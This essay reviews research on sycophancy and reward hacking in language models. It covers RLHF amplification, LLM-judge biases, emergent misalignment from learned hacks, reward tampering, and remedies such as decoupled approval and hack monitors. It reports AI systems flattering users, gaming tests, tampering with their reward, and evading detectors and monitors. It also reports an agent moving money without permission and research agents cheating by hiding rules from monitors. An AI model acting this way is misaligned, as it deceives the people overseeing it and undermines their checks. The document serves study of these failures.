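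OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which it released on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's explanation that the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that some testers found the model slightly "off", but that OpenAI launched it because trials with users had gone well. Those trials were unlikely to expose the fault because they also measured what users liked.

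OpenAI blamed a combination of changes, so the case doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. The Decoder's *What OpenAI wants to learn from its failed ChatGPT update* reports that ChatGPT's memory feature made the sycophancy stronger. A later experiment by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, makes this plausible. They placed a short profile of the user directly before a message that invited undeserved agreement. The profile made such agreement more common in all 14 models they tested, by 7 percentage points on average.

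### Does preference training cause it?

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive when training on preferences should make a model more sycophantic. Let $A = 1$ if an answer endorses the user's false belief and $A = 0$ if it doesn't, let $r$ be the reward, and let $\eta$ be the strength of optimization. Under ideal training, the probability of agreement changes by

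$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(A,\, e^{\eta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\eta r}\big]},$$

with both terms computed over the starting model's answers. Suppose that the starting model agrees 20% of the time, that agreement always earns 1 point more than correction, and that $\eta = 1$. Training then raises the rate to about 40%. If correction earns the extra point instead, the rate falls to about 8%. A model that never agrees at the start will not begin to, so this mechanism amplifies sycophancy but can't create it.

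Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models and found that, on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, responses that agreed with the user's mistake received a higher average reward. Best-of-$n$ sampling increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts.

Human ratings show only a weak preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three datasets, including the one that Sharma and colleagues used. For each, they took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of the preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. One exception was Chatbot Arena, where the difference was 23.4 points for mistaken claims about morals and relationships. For the same kind of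 claims, it was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The preference for agreement therefore seems to depend a good deal on how developers collect ratings.

Developers train a base model to predict text, then fine-tune it on example answers, then train it on preferences. To find out when sycophancy appears, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, ran three sycophancy tests on three open models at each stage. After fine-tuning on examples, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

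Three of those four increases were in OLMo 3, the model that Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. This partly explains why they concluded that sycophancy emerges during preference training. OLMo 3's largest single increase after fine-tuning came after preference training, in a final stage that rewarded answers based on automatic checks. Its tendency to echo users' opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in that stage.

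Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that "sycophancy" covers two behaviors. One is giving weight to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model they tested did this, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. The other is dropping an answer when the user objects. Base models mostly kept their answers when told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", while all the later versions dropped theirs more often, including those that had not yet had preference training. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the later versions adopted it on 12 to 52% of questions if the suggestion came with the question, but on 61 to 100% if it came after they had answered.

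The two studies reached different results for base models. When Yang and colleagues objected to base models' correct answers, the models gave up 59 to 78% of them, more than the same models did after fine-tuning. The objections became increasingly forceful, some included arguments and citations, and another model graded the written replies. Yao and colleagues used a bare objection and measured the probabilities of lettered options. Both studies mostly tested models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so neither establishes what happens in the largest commercial systems. Together, their results make it unlikely that sycophancy starts with preference training, though such training can clearly add to it.

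### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly replace human raters with LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers. Weng describes two biases of such judges, both from papers published in 2023. One is position bias, found by Peiyi Wang and colleagues. Even when instructed to ignore the order of the answers, GPT-4 favored the first and ChatGPT the second. The researchers measured this bias by the conflict rate, the share of comparisons in which swapping the answers changes the verdict. The rate was higher when the answers were close in quality.

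Grading each pair in both orders corrects much of this bias. If the judge adds a fixed bonus $b$ to whichever answer comes first, and the answers would otherwise score $s_1$ and $s_2$, their average scores are $s_1 + b/2$ and $s_2 + b/2$, so the bonus cancels when they are compared. Wang and colleagues also had the judge write out its reasons before scoring, and they had people review the pairs with the least consistent verdicts.

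The other bias is self-preference. Yiqi Liu and colleagues had models including T5, GPT-2 and GPT-3 grade summaries, and the models tended to favor their own. This is probably more dangerous in training than position bias, because a policy can learn to write in the style its judge favors. Position bias mostly adds noise when answers are randomly ordered, since the policy can't control where its answer appears.

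Weng noted that these models were dated and wanted to see results for newer ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found another weakness in a more recent setup, though they did not test either bias. They asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The instructions for social harmony included rewarding answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". They then trained a small Llama model on scores from a judge that used these instructions. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases when the instructions promoted such a value, and in 36.9% when they promoted its opposite.

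The difference is small, and the 20 values were chosen because they seemed likely to produce it. With 20 random values, the effect went in both directions. Better instructions can also make a judge quite reliable. The judge used for evaluation had information about whether the user's claim was valid, and it matched the majority of human labelers on 275 of 299 answers. It graded one answer at a time, which rules out position bias.

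### Hacking without training

Best-of-$n$ sampling shows that a policy can exploit a judge even when the policy's weights are fixed. Repeated feedback can also lead to such exploitation, which Weng calls in-context reward hacking. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), one language model writes an essay and another judges it. The judge gives scores and suggestions based on written criteria, the author revises, and the cycle repeats. Human annotators grade the essays separately, and hacking occurs when the judge's scores diverge from theirs.

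Weng reports that the gap tended to be larger when the judge and author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and that this mattered more than how many rounds they saw. A judge that sees only the current essay can't be swayed by its own earlier advice, which suggests that a simple precaution is to have a fresh judge give the final grade.

In the other study she describes, by Alexander Pan and colleagues, the feedback comes from the outside world. In one experiment, a model repeatedly rewrote a tweet to make it more engaging, and the tweets became more toxic as engagement rose. Rewording the prompt reduced the problem only slightly. In another, a model had to pay a user's invoice but got an error saying there were insufficient funds. It learned to move money from other accounts without permission. Across 144 simulated tasks, more rounds of error messages helped models recover from errors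 but also led to more serious violations of the user's constraints.

Weng calls Alexander Pan's study a follow-up to the essay-editing study led by Jane Pan, but it appeared in February 2024 and the essay-editing study appeared in July. The two papers have no authors in common. Weng cites both as "Pan et al.", which may explain the mistake. Alexander Pan's study is closer to his earlier work on misspecified rewards, which he also wrote with Jacob Steinhardt.

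Weng's two conclusions about model size look contradictory if the studies behind them are confused. She writes that smaller models are more prone to in-context reward hacking, and later that scaling up makes it worse. The first conclusion is about the judge, because essays graded by GPT-3.5 showed more hacking than essays graded by GPT-4. The second is about the writer, because larger Claude models produced more toxic tweets when rewriting them. The studies also measured different harms, inflated grades in the first and toxicity in the second. Both results are consistent with a weak judge being easier to fool and a strong writer being better at fooling it. The evidence about judges is less clear, because by her account the same model played both roles, so replacing the judge may have replaced the writer as well. If both results hold more widely, the riskiest combination is a strong model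 revising its work for a weak judge.

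## Whether hacking spreads to new tasks, and how to prevent it

A model that has learned one exploit might only repeat it, or it might become more likely to exploit new flaws. The second possibility is more worrying because developers can usually fix a loophole they know about. Weng describes two experiments from 2024 that tested whether this happens.

In one study, which Weng cites as "Kei et al.", researchers wrote eight sets of multiple-choice questions in which a dishonest or harmful answer earned the highest score. They trained GPT-3.5 on four sets and tested it on the other four. They used expert iteration, in which the model writes several answers to each question, a grader picks the highest-scoring one, and developers fine-tune the model on the chosen answers and repeat the process. After 15 rounds, the model chose the hack 2.6 times as often, on average, on the sets it had not trained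 on. The smallest increase was 1 percentage point, on questions where an email assistant could bury a complaint about itself. The largest was 19 points, on questions where the model could choose a program that passed a faulty test over a sound program.

The model also wrote private notes before answering. After training, more of these notes dealt with what the reader believed and how the answer would be graded, so the model may have carried over a habit of thinking about graders. But the hack was always one of the options, and the study didn't test whether the model could find one on its own. The model exploited flaws in the scoring, so Weng's summary that models "exhibit flaws in supervised training" is a slip.

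The other experiment, by Carson Denison and colleagues, used a curriculum of increasingly serious ways to cheat. A version of Claude 2 trained only to be helpful earned reward for agreeing with a user's politics, then for flattering a user's poem, then for marking unfinished checklist items as done. Training on the easier stages made cheating more common in the later ones. After the full curriculum, the model sometimes tampered with its own reward, which nobody had trained it to do.

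Tampering stayed very rare. The model changed its reward and avoided detection less than once in 1,000 attempts, and even when training directly rewarded hacking, it changed its reward less than 1% of the time. Denison and colleagues then retrained the model on honest examples from the first two stages, where cheating is easy to spot. This made tampering less likely, though Weng doesn't say by how much. The experiment shows that mild cheating can lead to tampering, but we can't infer much from these rates about how often that would happen in ordinary training.

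### From hacking to wider misalignment

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether learning to hack also leads a model to bad behavior that earns no reward (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*). They described some hacks to a model in its prompt or trained it on invented articles and papers about them (synthetic document fine-tuning). They then trained it by reinforcement learning on Anthropic's coding tasks, which were vulnerable to those hacks, and ran six tests of its behavior outside those tasks. The model that had learned to hack also pretended to share its developers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when narrow training produces broadly harmful behavior.

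Three remedies worked: preventing the hacks, varied safety training with human feedback, and inoculation prompting. Inoculation prompting adds a line to the training prompt saying that hacking is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to hack but doesn't become broadly misaligned. One explanation is that a model that hacks against its developers' wishes learns to act as a bad model would, but with permission it learns only that hacking is allowed there.

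Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because Claude's weights and Anthropic's training tasks are private. In 2026, attempts to reproduce it with open models gave conflicting results.

The closest replication, *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, came out in March from the UK AI Security Institute. Golechha, Black and Bloom trained four models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. All four learned to use the hacks when the prompt described them, even though it also included an instruction not to use them. Misalignment was uneven, and the worst of these runs had overall misalignment scores of 4.0 to 6.4%. One run with synthetic documents scored 12.8%, mostly because of a single scenario in which the model could frame a colleague for its own benefit and did so 65% of the time.

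Golechha and colleagues could not confirm that inoculation works. On the two tests that showed the most misalignment, models trained with inoculation prompts had the highest rates, the opposite of Anthropic's result, but they ran each prompt only once. They also found that a stronger KL penalty could make a model write an honest attempt at the problem and then hack anyway. These runs showed less misalignment, possibly because the model's written reasoning no longer revealed it.

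Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, found essentially no broad misalignment. They trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a wide variety of hackable coding tasks without telling either model about the hacks. Both models learned to hack and also began hacking more often on unfamiliar tasks, though they often gave up after trying one exploit. They showed about zero misalignment on Anthropic's six tests, except that Kimi sometimes failed one test, as it had before training. The same models became misaligned when fine-tuned on examples of insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that their models learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition, but they accept that their training may have been too weak.

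The clearest confirmation is *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, September 2026), which trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong, so an honest solution would fail. The model ended up hacking almost every time. Its misalignment score, an average of ten measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.25 and 0.36 in each of five runs. With inoculation prompts, the scores were close to those of models that never learned to hack.

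They also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model then spoke well of hacking and defended this view when challenged. After learning to hack, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. Unlike permission in the training prompt, a favorable opinion of hacking did not help, so a model's stated opinion of hacking is a poor predictor of how further training will affect it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment so that it appears only in certain contexts. Developers should therefore test an inoculated model with prompts that resemble its training as well as ordinary ones.

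Some researchers struggled to get models to hack. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI, an open research group, built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. EleutherAI then fine-tuned larger models on half the exploit types and tested them on the rest. When asked to hack, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new exploits. Without that request, GPT-OSS still hacked in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%.

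The type of exploit matters as well as the model. In a separate experiment with a single easy loophole, even the 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 learned to hack in every run within about 100 training steps. The evidence so far suggests that the effect Anthropic found can happen outside its own systems, but not that it usually results from learning to hack.

### The remedies in the essay

Weng reviews three kinds of remedy: changes to reinforcement learning, detection of hacking, and analysis of preference data. She begins with ten proposals from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The table groups them by what they change and gives the main limitation of each.

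| What changes | Proposal | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Have a second agent look for behavior that scores well but that people rate badly | It must be more powerful than the agent it checks |
| Reward | Cap the maximum reward | A cleaning robot can still close its eyes to avoid seeing dirt |
| Reward | Make learned rewards resistant to inputs designed to fool them | This covers only some hacks |
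| Reward | Combine several rewards | One behavior may fool them all |
| Reward | Learn the reward in advance and then fix it | It can't improve later |
| Agent | Penalize plans to replace the reward function | The agent must plan using a model of the world |
| Agent | Hide from the agent how its reward is produced | None given |
| Agent | Make the agent indifferent to certain variables | Designers must pick the right variables |
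| Surroundings | Isolate the agent from its reward and test the code carefully | Some bugs will remain |
| Surroundings | Plant loopholes as trip wires and watch for their use | A capable agent may recognize them |

Amodei and colleagues offered these ideas as preliminary and did not test them. Weng leaves out most of the limitations, which makes the ideas, especially reward caps and trip wires, look stronger than they are. She does add the useful caveat that RLHF depends on learning the reward in advance, and the resulting reward models easily pick up unwanted traits.

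#### Decoupled approval

Weng's next remedy, decoupled approval, is meant to stop an agent from learning to tamper with its feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, have a supervisor rate possible actions by their overall consequences. Each training step works as follows:

1. In state $s$, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy: an action $a$ to take and a query $k$ to have rated.
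2. It takes $a$, which may tamper with the feedback.
3. The supervisor gives $k$ an honest rating $\delta(s,k)$, but the agent receives $\delta(s,k) + c$, where $c$ is whatever the tampering added.
4. Training uses this number to change the probability of $k$, not of $a$.

Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to any rating given at that step. In ordinary training, the agent receives 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose it uses decoupled approval and currently picks each action half the time. Tampering then adds 5 on average to every rating, whichever action the agent asks about. Working gets an average rating of 6 and tampering gets 5, which preserves the true difference of 1.

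In general, because $a$ and $k$ are independent, the expected effect of the corruption on the update is

$$\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = 0.$$

The second factor is always zero because the probabilities of all actions must sum to 1. The argument holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every rating, so it would fail if an agent could raise the rating of tampering alone.

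Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples and could disturb the blocks that stored their feedback. A standard agent tampered in 78% of episodes. Decoupled approval reduced this to 12% with one learning algorithm and 6% with another. An agent whose feedback was out of reach also registered as tampering in 6% of episodes, so 6% was the lowest rate that could be expected.

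Decoupling explains only part of the reduction in tampering. The same two algorithms tampered in only 26% and 18% of episodes when they used approval without decoupling, probably because an agent that considers only the current step has no incentive to create future chances to tamper. The supervisor's ratings were also unrealistically good because they came from a network trained on the true rewards.

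Weng correctly explains that decoupled approval samples the action to be rated independently of the action the agent takes, but then writes that feedback arrives before the agent acts. That is true of a different scheme, in which a person approves each action before the agent takes it. In decoupled approval, the rating can arrive after the agent has tampered with the feedback, and the independent sampling protects against that tampering.

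#### Detecting hacks and examining the data

Pan and colleagues treated hacking as an anomaly to detect. They measured how far a policy's choices differed from those of a trusted policy, whose behavior people had judged acceptable, and took a large difference as a sign of hacking. They tested three detectors on five versions of their traffic and COVID simulations. They compared the detectors by the probability that each gives a randomly chosen bad policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which would be 50% for guessing.

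The detectors scored between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one version. The detector that did best on COVID, with 88%, scored only 57% on one of the traffic tasks. A developer would not know in advance which detector to trust. A detector could also flag a policy that is unusual because it is better.

An agent can learn to evade a detector used during its training. Uesato and colleagues trained a tampering detector that flagged every episode in which a separate agent tampered. When they penalized a new agent for triggering it, that agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

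For language models, Weng turns to the preference data. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) examined 160,800 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset and a small open reward model trained on them. In 26% of pairs, the reward model scored the answer people had rejected above the one they had chosen. The version from before this training had disagreed with people on 43% of pairs. Training therefore helped overall, but it also reversed a correct ranking in 8% of pairs.

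Errors in the human labels probably explain some of the 26% that Weng reports as the reward model resisting human preferences. GPT-4 Turbo, which Revel and colleagues used as an independent labeler, agreed with the human labels on 86% of the pairs that the reward model ranked correctly both before and after training, but on only 34% of the pairs that the reward model ranked wrongly both times. When two separately trained models disagree with the same human label, the label may be wrong. Developers can use the analysis to choose which pairs to recheck, but Revel and colleagues did not test whether correcting the labels reduces hacking.

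### What researchers have tested since

Weng's claim that remedies were scarce in 2024 is most accurate for methods that stop a language model from learning to hack. Decoupled approval and the anomaly detectors came from simulations, and the preference study diagnosed a problem rather than fixing it. Her essay offers practical help beyond its short section on remedies, because other sections describe Denison's retraining and several ways to correct for biased LLM judges.

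*Steering RL Training*, a benchmark from December 2025, compares remedies directly. It trains Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a loophole that lets the model replace the function that tests its code. Before training, the model hacked or tried to in 0.09% of cases. After training with the loophole, it hacked 79% of the time, compared with about 0% after the same training without the loophole.

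Most of the remedies rely on a monitor that flags suspected hacks. Developers can then subtract a penalty from a flagged answer's reward or screen the answer out so the model doesn't learn from it. The benchmark included a perfect monitor, deliberately weakened versions of it, a probe that reads the model's internal activity, and an LLM judge (Claude Haiku 4.5). Each combination had three runs.

| Remedy | Result after training |
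|---|---|
| None | 79% hacking |
| Perfect monitor, penalty | About 0% hacking |
| Perfect monitor, screening | 0.9% hacking |
| 90% accurate monitor, penalty | 15% hacking on average; one run learned to hack |
| Probe, penalty | 0% hacking |
| Probe, screening | One run learned to hack |
| LLM judge, screening | Two runs learned to hack |

With a perfect monitor, the model also solved more problems than the one trained without the loophole. Real developers won't have such a monitor, so the results for the probe and the judge are more relevant. Penalties based on the probe worked, although the probe was only about 80% accurate. The judge's accuracy fell to about 50% during training, but it still caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks, and using it for penalties gave some protection. However, it also penalized many honest answers, and the model became worse at programming.

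Penalties worked better than screening because they actively discourage hacking, but they can still be too small. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of hacks and the penalty exactly cancels the reward for a correct answer. A hack then earns a tenth of that reward on average, which can be more than an honest attempt earns on a problem the model can't solve. The model may also learn to evade the monitor. In one run with the LLM judge, answers grew much longer, and the judge was worse at spotting hacks in long answers.

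Inoculation prompting gave only modest and very uneven protection in the benchmark. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's result, because the benchmark measured whether the model still hacked after the prompt was removed, while Anthropic measured whether hacking led to other misconduct. A developer who wants to prevent both would need a monitor as well as a prompt. The benchmark covers one small model, one loophole and three runs per remedy, so small differences between remedies mean little.

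AI systems have also begun to look for remedies. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods against ten failures, including sycophancy and reward hacking, in models with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, then repeated this process for up to 48 hours. The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement achieved, so raising a result from 0.6 to 0.8, where 1 is perfect, counted as one half. The overall score combined several tests and was zero if any one of them did not improve.

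For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved results on a test that the agents never saw. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced researchers for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea each time. The comparison favors the agents because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the researchers could not. The methods repair models whose faults are already measurable, which is easier than preventing a model from finding a new exploit during training.

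Weng had hoped to write a separate post on remedies, but she has since covered parts of the subject in other posts. One is *Why We Think* (May 2025), about models that reason before they answer. In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (July 2026), she lists reward hacking among the unsolved problems of AI systems that improve themselves and suggests that the evaluator should probably sit outside the loop being optimized.

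Chen and colleagues' study used that arrangement. A separate program scored the agents' methods, the operating system blocked access to the hidden test, and monitors checked the agents' code. Even so, 2.4% of 1,601 agent runs involved cheating. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance, some built training data to imitate the tests, and some hid a broken rule from the monitor. Chen and colleagues excluded the runs they caught.
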